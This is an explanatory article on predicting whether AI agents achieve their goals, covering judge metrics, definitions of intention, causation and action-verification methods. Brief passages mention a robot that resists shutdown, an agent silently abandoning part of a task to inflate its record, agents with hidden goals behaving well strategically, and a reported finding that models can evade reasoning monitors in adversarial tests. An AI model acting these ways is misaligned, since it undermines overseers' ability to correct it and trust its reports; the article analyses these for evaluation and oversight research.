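# Predicting whether an AI agent's actions achieve its intended goals

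## The prediction task and its measures

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and reading the results. A success predictor is any system that estimates whether an agent has achieved or will achieve its goal. The predictor may be a second language model that reads the agent's work, a small classifier trained on earlier runs, or the agent itself when someone asks how confident it is. Prediction is hard mainly because an agent's actions are easy to log, while their effects can take a lot of time or work to check.

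The success rate is an older and coarser measure. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) ran 27 language models through eight environments, including an operating system, a database and a shopping site, and in several of these it scored a model by the share of tasks completed. A success rate describes an agent across many tasks, so it does not show whether a particular run succeeded, which is what a customer waiting for a refund needs to know.

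### One run, written down

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to move a flight to Friday and refund the fare difference. In its reasoning, the agent plans to cancel the old booking and make a new one. It cancels the booking, books a Friday seat and calls the refund tool, which returns "request accepted". The agent then reports that the refund is done.

A refund request marked "accepted" may not have been paid. If "accepted" only means that the request has joined a queue, no money has moved, and a fare rule could still stop the refund. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, similarly separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide's sample test for a refund agent looks up the refund record and requires the status "processed".

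*τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer service, tests agents on tasks very like this one. Its airline agent books, changes and cancels flights and handles refunds. The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit yes before making it. An agent that cancelled the old ticket without that yes would break the policy even if the customer got both the seat and the money.

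Some notation helps. Let x be the user's instruction. At step t the agent writes some reasoning rₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ. The trace of a run is the whole sequence, and the history before step t is

hₜ = (x, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁).

In the flight example, r₁ is the plan to cancel and rebook, a₃ is the call to the refund tool, and o₃ is "request accepted". The outcome Y is 1 if the run achieved the goal and 0 if it did not. A prediction estimates P(Y = 1 | hₜ), the probability of success given the history so far. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses the same expression. It argues for predicting the final outcome instead of the correctness of the current step because long tasks have many valid paths, so there is often no single correct next action to score against.

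Papers differ slightly in how they treat the agent's reasoning. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) includes it in the trace, as above. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) leaves it out of the predictor's input because, in its tests, the reasoning did not improve predictions made from the actions and observations. Those tests covered one type of predictor on a handful of benchmarks, but they suggest that an agent's stated purpose may carry less information about success than one would guess.

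Partial observability and a binary outcome both limit what any predictor can do in this set-up. Liu and colleagues model an agent's environment as partially observable, which means that the agent sees observations and never the full state. The airline's ledger is part of the state, while "request accepted" is only an observation. Even a predictor that reads the trace perfectly might therefore be right to give success a probability of only 0.7, because the trace doesn't show whether the run succeeded. Y is also binary, so a run that secures the Friday seat but no refund gets a 0, the same as a run that does nothing. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the binary outcome but adds a separate score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent carried out each part of the task. Y also depends on which goal the run is measured against, since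 the agent's goal can differ from the task the user assigned.

### Before, during and after

A prediction made before an action is based on the least evidence. In the flight example, it would use the instruction, the plan and whatever the predictor can look up about Friday's seats. It is also the only prediction made early enough to keep the old ticket if Friday turns out to be full. A prediction made during the run, such as after the new booking has gone through, can use real tool results and still leave time to intervene before the refund call.

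After the run, the predictor reads the whole trace. Y is mostly settled by then, so "prediction" means estimating an outcome that the predictor cannot see. A language model in this role is usually called a judge.

In the preprint *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a predictor for each stage and tested them on 100 software repair tasks. The early predictor could read the code but not run or change it. The middle one gave estimates after the coding agent had taken 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, and the late one inspected the finished patch.

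Developers mostly want late predictions, to score tests. Anthropic recommends ordinary code checks where a test can verify the result, and model judges, checked by people, for tasks with many acceptable answers. Developers also use judges to select which runs to train the next model on. Gill and colleagues used predictions during training runs too. They stopped an attempt once the predicted probability of success was high or low enough, and used the prediction as the result. This cut training computation by up to 47.3%, with performance close to the baseline.

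Operators, the people who run an agent as a service, have to decide which work a person should review. Kaddour and colleagues describe a scheme that sends work with a low estimated chance of success to a human reviewer and lets work with a high estimate pass without review. For a run still in progress, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) lists the options as stopping it, asking a person for help or changing the agent's strategy.

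### Counting verdicts

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs of the flight agent, 800 succeed, so the base rate (the share of runs that succeed) is 80%. A judge reads every trace and passes 90% of the successful runs and 30% of the failed ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Run failed | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

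Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, here (720 + 140) / 1,000, or 86%. Precision is the share of passed runs that really succeeded, 720 / 780, or about 92%. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, 720 / 800, or 90%. These figures are respectable, but the false pass rate, the share of failed runs that the judge passes, is 60 / 200, or 30%. In those 60 runs, customers would be told that their refund was done when it was not.

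Precision and the false pass rate both depend on the 60 failed runs that the judge passed, but they divide that number by different totals. Those runs make up 8% of all the runs the judge passed and 30% of all the runs that failed. The 8% matters most when the judge selects training data, because it is the share of the selected runs that are failures. Lù and colleagues make precision their main measure for this reason. The 30% matters more to an operator who relies on the judge to catch failures.

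Precision also moves with the base rate. If b is the base rate, s the share of successes the judge passes and f the false pass rate, then

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

The same judge, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 throughout, looks very different on easy and hard workloads:

| Base rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of the best constant verdict | Precision | False pass rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
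| 30% | 76% | 70% (fail everything) | 56% | 30% | 0.51 |
| 80% | 86% | 80% (pass everything) | 92% | 30% | 0.58 |
| 95% | 89% | 95% (pass everything) | 98% | 30% | 0.34 |

In the bottom row, where 95% of runs succeed, a predictor that passes every run is 95% accurate and the judge is only 89% accurate, even though the judge catches 35 of the 50 failures and the other predictor catches none.

Real base rates cover much of this range. In the three large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, between 17% and 48% of runs succeeded. None of the twelve model judges that Lù and colleagues tested on web tasks got above 70% precision overall, so about three in ten of the runs that the best judge passed were failures according to the experts. The agents in that study were fairly weak, with success rates between 0% and 55% on the three benchmarks for which the paper reports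 them separately. This probably explains some of the low precision, and the same judges would have higher precision on stronger agents.

Cohen's kappa is an attempt to correct for this sort of thing. It compares the observed agreement between two raters, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that they would reach by chance if each kept its own overall pass rate:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

In the 80% case, the runs succeed 80% of the time and the invented judge passes 78% of them, so chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.668, and κ = (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) ≈ 0.58. A judge that passes every run gets a kappa of exactly 0 at any base rate. Raw agreement and kappa can rank two judges differently. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares automatic checks with human judgments on 400 runs and reports 84.0% agreement with a kappa of 0.640. The agreement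 is lower than the invented judge's 86%, but the kappa is higher because passes and failures were more evenly mixed. The two reported figures imply chance agreement of about 56%.

No kappa value is a natural threshold for success, so researchers usually compare a predictor's kappa with the agreement between human annotators. Rosset and colleagues had people label one set of web tasks, and the annotators' kappa with one another was only 0.53 to 0.57.

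The same paper reports a real case similar to the invented one. Rosset and colleagues compared the model judge that comes with WebVoyager, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, with their own more elaborate verifier on 593 runs. Measured against the verifier, the WebVoyager judge was 78% accurate, but it passed 72% of the runs that the verifier failed, and kappa was 0.33. The verifier is itself a language model system, and a strict one. In separate tests against human labels, it rejected nearly a third of the runs that people counted as successes, so some of the WebVoyager judge's apparent false passes were probably correct. Even so, 78% accuracy is a poor summary of the judge's performance, because it passed about 91% of the runs, and passing all of them would have given 71% accuracy.

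### Scores and probabilities

Many predictors give a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and turning scores into verdicts requires a cut-off. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. If three successes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.3, the success scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

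The flight judge can only answer pass or fail, but it still has an AUROC, which is 0.80. This value is the same in every row of the table above because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. That makes AUROC useful for comparing predictors across workloads. However, a predictor with a good AUROC can have any precision, and an operator can't use AUROC to choose a cut-off.

AUROC also does not measure whether scores are accurate as probabilities. Halving every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Calibration is a separate requirement that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the runs that a predictor puts at 80% should succeed. Researchers often summarise it with expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins (Hathidara uses ten of equal width), calculate the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the actual success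 rate, and average the gaps in proportion to bin size.

The Brier score is another common summary and rewards both ranking and calibration. It is the average of (p − Y)², where p is the prediction, so lower is better. A prediction of 0.9 for the refund run scores 0.81 if the money never arrives, while a prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25. If the true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The prediction affects only the second term, which is zero when p = q, so the best strategy is to report one's actual estimate of q.

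Kaddour and colleagues show that a predictor can be well calibrated and still be poor at ranking successes above failures. Predictors built on GPT-5.2-Codex, reviewing finished patches, gave an average success probability of 73% when 35% of the patches worked. Their calibration error was 0.42. A standard statistical rescaling reduced it to 0.01 but kept the order of the scores, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58, barely better than guessing. A predictor that assigned every patch a 35% probability would also be almost perfectly calibrated on those tasks, but it wouldn't help decide which patches to review.

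### Which class is "positive"

Precision, recall and false positive rate depend on which of the two outcomes is called "positive". The definitions above use success. Researchers who want to stop bad runs early often use failure instead, in which case a false positive, for example, is a successful run that was predicted to fail.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stop coding agents that look likely to fail. Their paper, *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, defines recall as the share of failing runs caught and the false positive rate as the share of successful runs wrongly aborted. For Rosset and colleagues, a false positive is instead a failed run that the verifier credits as a success. With success as the positive class, the flight judge has a recall of 90%, a false positive rate of 30% and a precision of 92%. If its "fail" verdicts were used to stop runs, its recall would be 70% and its false positive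 rate 10% under Wang and colleagues' definitions. Its precision would be 64%, because 80 of the 220 runs it judged to be failures had succeeded. Only AUROC stays the same, provided the scores are reversed along with the labels.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, also stop runs early and train their detectors to predict failure, but their "recall" is the share of successful runs that the monitor does not stop. Their 95% recall target is thus equivalent to Wang and colleagues' 5% false positive target, since both allow the monitor to stop one successful run in twenty.

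## What counts as the goal an agent intended

In the notation above, Y is 1 if a run achieved "the goal", but people use that phrase for at least four things. The assigned task is what the user asked for, such as the Friday flight and the refund. What the user really wanted may go further, such as getting to a wedding on Friday afternoon and having the money for a hotel. For developers testing the agent, the goal is a condition that a program can check, such as a Friday reservation and a refund marked "processed". The intended goal is the outcome the agent itself was trying to bring about.

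These often coincide, but in each of the following invented runs at least one is met while another fails.

| What happens | Assigned task | What the user wanted | Test condition | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent books a late Friday flight and the refund arrives, but the customer misses the wedding | Met | Failed | Met | Met |
| The refund is "processed", but the money goes to a card that the customer has closed | Failed | Failed | Met | Failed |
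| The agent misreads the fare rules, decides to give a voucher instead of a refund, and does so | Failed | Failed | Failed | Met |
| The agent refunds the customer by bank transfer, which the refund record doesn't show | Met | Met | Failed | Met |

A predictor trained on the results of a test estimates whether a run will pass that test, even if its developers call the output a probability of success. The table also shows why it is useful to know the intended goal. The voucher run failed because the agent pursued the wrong goal, while the closed-card run failed because a sensible action didn't work. Clearer fare rules might prevent the voucher failure but wouldn't prevent the card failure.

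### Intention as a reason for acting

Philosophers have no agreed theory of intention, and applying the word to AI systems is even more contentious. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by an agent's reasons for choosing an action. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would become just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth.

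The formal version compares policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. Let EU(π) be the utility that the agent expects from its actual policy π, and let π̂ be an alternative that it could have followed. Let O be a set of outcomes and W the circumstances in which the agent means to cause them. The agent intentionally causes O if, for some π̂,

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with O fixed in W as it would be under π),

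and no smaller choice of O or W satisfies the inequality.

Suppose the flight agent values the Friday seat and the refund at 1 each and expects its policy to secure both, so EU(π) = 2. The alternative, the same run without the refund call, is worth 1. If something else guaranteed the refund, the alternative would be worth 2, the same as EU(π). The inequality therefore holds, and the agent intends the refund.

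The refund call also sends the customer an automatic email. Guaranteeing the email without the call leaves the alternative at 1, so the email is a side effect that the agent does not intend. The same reasoning applies to side effects that an agent foresees. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would be no less keen to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Lawyers call intent in this sense direct intent, as opposed to indirect intent, which includes almost certain side effects. An agent can therefore achieve what it intended and still do foreseeable harm.

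An agent intends the means it uses to reach its goal, unlike the side effects. If the airline's system won't issue a new ticket while the old one is valid, the agent has to cancel the old one first. If the cancellation were guaranteed to happen anyway, the agent could skip that step and do just as well, so it intends the cancellation even though it has no interest in cancelling for its own sake. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans and operate the machine, and also to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready.

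The requirement that no smaller set will do is meant for agents with several reasons for acting. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. Only the full set explains her donation, so she intends all three. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter, but adding the newsletter to the set makes no difference to her choice, so the requirement excludes it.

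All of these expected utilities are based on the agent's own beliefs about the world, so an agent can intend a refund that never arrives. This makes it possible to ask whether an intended goal was achieved. An agent also can't intentionally cause something it believes it can't influence. If it knows that the airline refunds certain fares automatically, it does not intentionally cause those refunds, even if it wants them.

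The definition assumes that the agent maximises utility using a causal model. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far this is true of language models.

### Causing the outcome

Suppose a fare rule blocks the agent's refund request. A clerk who doesn't know about the request then refunds the fare difference as a goodwill gesture. The refund record has the status "processed" and the customer has the money. The outcome the agent intended occurred, but the agent's actions did not achieve it, since the customer would have received the money without them.

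An action therefore achieves a goal only if it causes the intended end state. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. The flight agent's model contains no clerk, so this theorem can't be used to determine where the money really came from.

Whether the refund call mattered is a counterfactual question, because it is about what would have happened without the call, given everything that did happen. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. Prediction requires only observed correlations. Working out the effect of an intervention requires knowing which variables cause which, and answering a counterfactual question requires knowing the underlying deterministic relationships between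 them.

A success predictor that learns P(Y = 1 | hₜ) from past runs makes the first kind of estimate. It could correctly give a refund a 90% chance at an airline where clerks pay nearly everyone, even if the agent's requests have no effect. Blocking the refund call in a random half of runs would show how much the calls matter on average, but not whether a particular call mattered.

Causation doesn't fully settle what an agent intended either. Philosophers including Roderick Chisholm and John Searle have discussed a case in which Louis plans to kill his uncle. Driving to his uncle's house, he gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His plan caused the death he wanted, but few people would say that he killed his uncle intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Ward and colleagues argue that since Louis didn't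 know the pedestrian was his uncle, he did not intend to run him over.

The agent's beliefs help less when its request leads to a refund in a deviant way. For example, the request might be malformed and crash the refund queue, and a clerk might then clear the backlog by paying every customer in it. The agent made the request to get the refund, and without the request there would have been no crash and no payment. The route from the request to the money is odd, but the definition includes no comparison between that route and the one the agent expected.

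A natural response is to require the outcome to come about roughly as the agent planned, but it is hard to decide how closely events must match the plan. If a clerk had read the blocked request and approved it by hand, most people would probably credit the agent, although its plan didn't include a clerk.

How much this matters depends on what the verdict is used for. The customer has the money in every version, but a developer who selected the crashed run as training data would train the next model to send malformed requests, and an operator who counted it as a success would overestimate how well the agent will do when no clerk steps in.

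### The agent's written reasoning

The easiest evidence to obtain about an agent's intention is what it writes in its reasoning. Sometimes its behaviour matches that reasoning. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and added that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, hinted at monkeys, and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey".

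But the reasoning is also text that the model generates, and it may not include what drove the action. An agent might favour one type of ticket because of a pattern in its training, but write only that it is looking for a suitable seat. The reasoning can also be wrong, for example if the agent cites a fare rule that played no part in its choice.

Developers have been relying on this evidence while warning that it may not last. According to Gizmodo, several researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee agents. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. It also found that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, largely in tests where it had instructed the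 model to do so. The company had seen no evidence of the model hiding one line of reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. The finding doesn't show that Astra's reasoning is misleading in everyday use, but it does make it harder to treat an agent's stated purpose as proof of what it intended.

An agent's stated purpose is better treated as a hypothesis, and Ward and colleagues' definition suggests a way to test it. If the agent says it is calling the refund tool to get the customer's money back, a developer can rerun the task with a record showing the airline has already refunded the customer. If the agent still calls the tool, it had some other reason, or at least did not find the stated one sufficient.

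### Inferring goals from behaviour

Ward and colleagues use this test to give a second, purely behavioural definition, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone fixes that outcome in advance. They prove that this definition matches the original for an agent that always adapts optimally and changes its policy only when it gains from the change.

The video game CoinRun illustrates the behavioural test. The player collects a coin that normally lies at the far right of the level. In earlier research, a trained agent kept running to the end of the level even when the researchers put the coin right in front of it, so the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so it passes the test for intending to get the coin. A full test would check every set of outcomes that includes the coin, which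 is infeasible in practice.

It is hard to fix one outcome for a language model without changing anything else. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused once the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to harmlessness relative to helpfulness. In either case, the added sentence did more than tell GPT-4 that the user already knew how to make C-4.

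Often an observer can only watch an agent and can't change its environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much watching can reveal about what an agent will do in a new environment. They assume that the agent chooses whatever maximises expected utility in its internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watches the agent. They call the second condition grounding. The observer sees the agent's inputs, its decisions and the resulting utility U, which lies between 0 and 1.

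Now suppose that some outside change fixes a variable at the value z. In context c, the observer can rule out a decision b if and only if, for some other decision a,

E_a[U | c, z] P_a(c, z) / (P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z)) > (E_b[U | c, z] P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)) / (P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)),

where P_a and E_a are probabilities and averages under decision a in the original environment. The left side is the lowest utility that the agent could expect from a, given the observations, and the right side is the highest that it could expect from b. The term 1 − P(z) appears because the observations don't show what would have happened in the remaining cases if something had forced them to z.

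The condition is demanding. If there is no further context and U is either 0 or 1, it reduces to

P_a(z, U = 1) + P_b(z, U = 0) > 1.

The sum can exceed 1 only if z already occurred more than half the time, averaged over the two decisions. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It then meets patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at a level seen in 40% of earlier cases. The sum is 0.6 for one treatment and 0.2 for the other, so the observer can rule out neither. They construct two internal models that fit the original data perfectly. In one, the first treatment works for 80% of the new patients and the second for 20%. In the other, the figures are 40% and 80%, so the AI would choose the second treatment instead.

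If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out any decision. The same is true if the agent pursues a hidden goal and the observer can assume nothing about how that goal relates to the measured utility. This last result matters most here, because someone trying to identify an agent's intended goal can't start by assuming they know it. Bellot and colleagues show that weaker bounds are possible if the hidden goal and the measured one are closely related.

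These results are compatible with Ward and colleagues' test, because an experimenter who can alter the environment and watch the agent respond has more information than someone who only watches. Bellot and colleagues' bounds also become tighter with observations from several altered environments. A judge that reads a single trace has less information than either observer, because it doesn't see the full range of the agent's behaviour, let alone what the agent would have done if the refund had already been paid.

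### A 2024 method and what followed

InferAct, an early system introduced by Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024) in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, tried to infer an agent's intent from a single trace. It ran when the agent was about to take an action that the researchers had marked as critical, such as clicking "Buy Now". A language model guessed the agent's task from its actions and observations so far, then checked whether completing that task would also complete the user's. For example, buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs fulfils a request for a vanity bench, but buying a vanity bench does not necessarily fulfil a request for a grey one with metal legs. If the check failed and the task might still be unfinished, the model checked whether the agent was making progress towards the user's task. If that check also failed, InferAct alerted the user.

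Fang and colleagues tested InferAct on online shopping, question answering and simulated household tasks, with three language models that are now several generations old. It beat the alternatives in eight of nine combinations of task and model on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights both verdicts equally. The margins varied a lot. On shopping, it scored 0.62 against 0.49 for the best alternative with Llama-3-70B, but only 0.57 against 0.54 with GPT-4-Turbo.

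The alerts were still useful. When the agent received written feedback on at most half of the shopping tasks, its success rate rose from 30% to about 48% over three rounds. It reached 57% when every task was checked. GPT-4-Turbo, which had access to the right answers, wrote the feedback in place of human users.

InferAct compared the agent's intended goal with the assigned task. Fang and colleagues assumed that the user's task was unambiguous, so InferAct did not consider what the user really wanted. It also could not easily separate intention from ability. In one example, the user asked for blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches and the agent chose custom-sized ones. The agent might have misunderstood the request, or understood it but clicked on the wrong product, and its actions could have been the same in either case. This distinction hardly matters for stopping a bad purchase, but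 it does for working out what the agent intended.

Later work has tried other ways of identifying intention. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), proposes numerical measures of agency and intention for reviewing cases where an autonomous system caused unintended harm. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that behaviour alone is inadequate evidence, partly because an agent may fail through lack of ability and an agent with bad goals may behave well when that serves them. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on an agent navigating a grid. The probes recovered a rough map, including the approximate positions of the agent and its target, as well as plans several moves long. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with what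 the probes found. The result is promising, but the grid was fully visible and the researchers knew the target in advance, neither of which is true of most office work.

Many of the predictors in the previous section avoid the problem by estimating directly whether the run will succeed at its assigned task. This is reasonable for an operator who only needs to know whether the refund went through, but it does not distinguish between the voucher and the closed card.

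### Changing, exploratory and partly met goals

Goals can change during a run. If Friday is full and the customer accepts Saturday, the assigned task has changed, and scoring the run against the original instruction would count it as a failure even though the customer is satisfied. If the refund tool keeps returning errors and the agent settles for the seat alone without saying so, only the intended goal has changed. Scoring that run against the agent's latest goal would count it as a success, and an agent could improve its record by giving up on anything difficult. The safer standard is the assigned task as the user last amended it. Ward and colleagues' definition offers little help here, because it treats the whole policy, including what to do if the tool fails, as a single decision.

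The definition can cover exploratory actions if the intended outcome is information. An agent that looks up Friday's flights isn't trying to make any particular flight appear, but it would skip the search if it already had the list. The search then achieves its purpose even if it shows that Friday is full, although that makes the assigned task less likely to succeed.

In one of Arghal and colleagues' grids, the agent picked up a key in 17% of runs although there was no door to open, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The agent could see the whole grid, so it had nothing to explore. The key may have briefly become a goal, or it may have drawn the agent off course without being a goal in any useful sense. These counts aren't enough to tell which.

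How much a partial success is worth depends on how the parts of the goal relate. Alice would not have donated for only one of her three benefits, so delivering one would not give her a third of what she wanted. Two airline customers might give an agent identical instructions, but if it gets them the Friday seat without the refund, one might be mostly satisfied while the other would rather have kept the old ticket.

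## Comparing an action's expected effect with its observed result

A run's goal can be hard to determine, but a single action usually has a narrower purpose. An action's expected effect is the change it was meant to produce. The smallest form of success prediction is to write down the expected effect, take the action, read the result and decide whether the effect occurred. Writing down the effect first matters because an agent that has already seen the result can describe its purpose to fit it.

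In the flight example, the agent expects its first action to cancel the old booking, and the tool returns "booking cancelled". It expects the second to reserve a Friday seat, and the tool returns a reservation number. The refund result is harder to judge, because "request accepted" could pass or fail the check depending on how the agent worded its expectation.

| Expected effect of the refund call | Does "request accepted" establish it? | What would |
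|---|---|---|
| The refund system has the request | Yes | The reply itself |
| The airline has issued the refund | No | A refund record marked "processed" |
| The customer has the money | No | A credit on the customer's card |

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, distinguishes the stages of a tool call. The system accepts the request, starts work, commits the effect and generates a response, which may or may not reach the agent. A "request accepted" message confirms only the first stage.

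Sometimes the agent can't tell what to do next. Suppose the refund call times out. If the refund went through, calling again may pay the customer twice. If it didn't, the customer won't get the money unless the agent calls again. Wang calls it operational ambiguity when two situations look identical to the agent but no next action is safe in both. A better model may guess more accurately, but it can't be right in both situations if they look the same. The airline could solve this by letting the agent look up the refund, or by giving each refund an identifier so that a repeated call has no further effect. In Wang's tests with lost responses, interfaces that protected against repeated calls in this second way reduced duplicate effects by 57 percentage points.

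### Checking expectations during a run

*As Expected?*, a preprint by Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), presents Expectation-Observation Consistency Verification (EOCV), which makes this comparison a routine step. The method is designed mainly to save money. An agent that calls its language model before every action always has the latest information, but each call costs money because the model has to process the history again. Planning several actions in one call is cheaper, but the later actions depend on guesses about how the earlier ones will turn out. EOCV plans up to five actions per call and writes a short expectation for each action it will check.

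The system doesn't check actions that only seek information, such as looking inside a drawer, because the agent can't predict what it will find. It carries them out, then discards any later action in the batch that isn't also a search for information, since the agent planned it without knowing what the search would show. In the flight example, the agent could search for Friday flights without predicting the result, but it would have to read the list before booking one. Unchecked actions made up 64% of the total in text environments and 59% in a visual one.

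For the remaining actions, the expectation is a plain description such as "You move the glass cup to the oven." If the environment returns text, a small model converts both the expectation and the text into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The check passes if the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, is above 0.6. If the environment returns an image, a vision-language model checks whether it matches the expectation.

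If an action passes the check, the agent carries out the next planned action without calling its model again. If the action fails, the agent discards the rest of the batch and makes a new plan from the latest observation. In one simulated science task, the agent couldn't put a cup in the oven because the oven was closed. An agent without checks turned on the oven anyway and waited. With EOCV, the agent dropped those steps and opened the oven before trying again.

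To test the checks, two graduate students labelled 300 pairs of expectations and observations from each of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Observations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Text | 100% | 100% |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks) | Text | 96.5% | 100% |
| EB-Habitat (household tasks) | Images | 89.4% | 87.1% |

The text results probably make the problem look easier than it is. ALFWorld replies in stock sentences, and the agent's instructions include examples of them, so an expectation can match the reply word for word. Replies from an airline's tools are less uniform. If the agent expects "refund issued" and the tool returns "Refund request accepted", the wording is close enough that a similarity check might well count it as a match, even though the refund may not have been issued.

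The image results are weaker than they look. Zhu and colleagues report that the checker was right about 202 of 232 actions that failed outright, but only 44 of 68 that went through. The published precision and recall fit these counts if a mismatch is the positive class and all 68 actions that went through had their expected effect. In that case, the checker raised false alarms on 35% of the actions that worked. Its accuracy was 82%, against 77% for always answering "mismatch", and its kappa was about 0.50.

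Even so, the checks recovered nearly all the points that the agents lost by planning in batches. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over two or three models per benchmark.

| Benchmark | One action per call | Batches without checks | EOCV | EOCV's token cost relative to one action per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 65% |
| ScienceWorld | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 | 69% |
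| EB-Habitat | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 71% |

Over 28 combinations of benchmark, model and planning method, EOCV's average score was within 0.05 points of the score with one action per call (95% confidence interval −0.34 to +0.43). Written expectations therefore let agents call the model less often with about the same success. They also helped more than error messages alone. Agents that replanned only when the environment reported a failure scored 3.7 points lower than EOCV on ALFWorld and 5.2 points lower on ScienceWorld, in tests with one model on each benchmark.

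### Looking for evidence against an action

EOCV checks an action after it has happened, which is too late to stop a ticket from being cancelled by mistake. The preprint *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes BlackSwan, a procedure that holds back any action that would change something and first tries to show that the action is wrong.

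Earlier methods mostly confirm that the conditions for an action hold. Oh and colleagues argue that a wrong action can pass every such check. In their example, a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list on the invitation, but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. The agent assumed that everyone invited had attended, and checks based on the same assumption won't reveal the mistake. The name BlackSwan refers to Karl Popper's point that a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, however many white swans have been seen.

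The procedure has three steps. If the flight agent proposed to cancel the old booking, it would first state the expected effect of that action alone, such as "this customer's original booking is cancelled". It would then list up to five specific ways the action could be wrong. For example, Friday might be full, or the booking reference might belong to someone else. Finally, it would test each suspicion using past observations and new read-only queries, and mark it as confirmed, dismissed or deferred.

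A single confirmed suspicion blocks the action, and the agent must draft a replacement. A deferred suspicion doesn't block the action, because some doubts, such as whether the refund call will hit a network error, can only be settled by acting. The agent gets at most three redrafts, after which the last version runs even if the test has blocked it.

The agent must finalize its list of suspicions before it looks for evidence. Oh and colleagues compare this to preregistration in science, where researchers commit to a hypothesis before collecting data. They argue that otherwise a model tends to list only the suspicions it predicts it can easily resolve.

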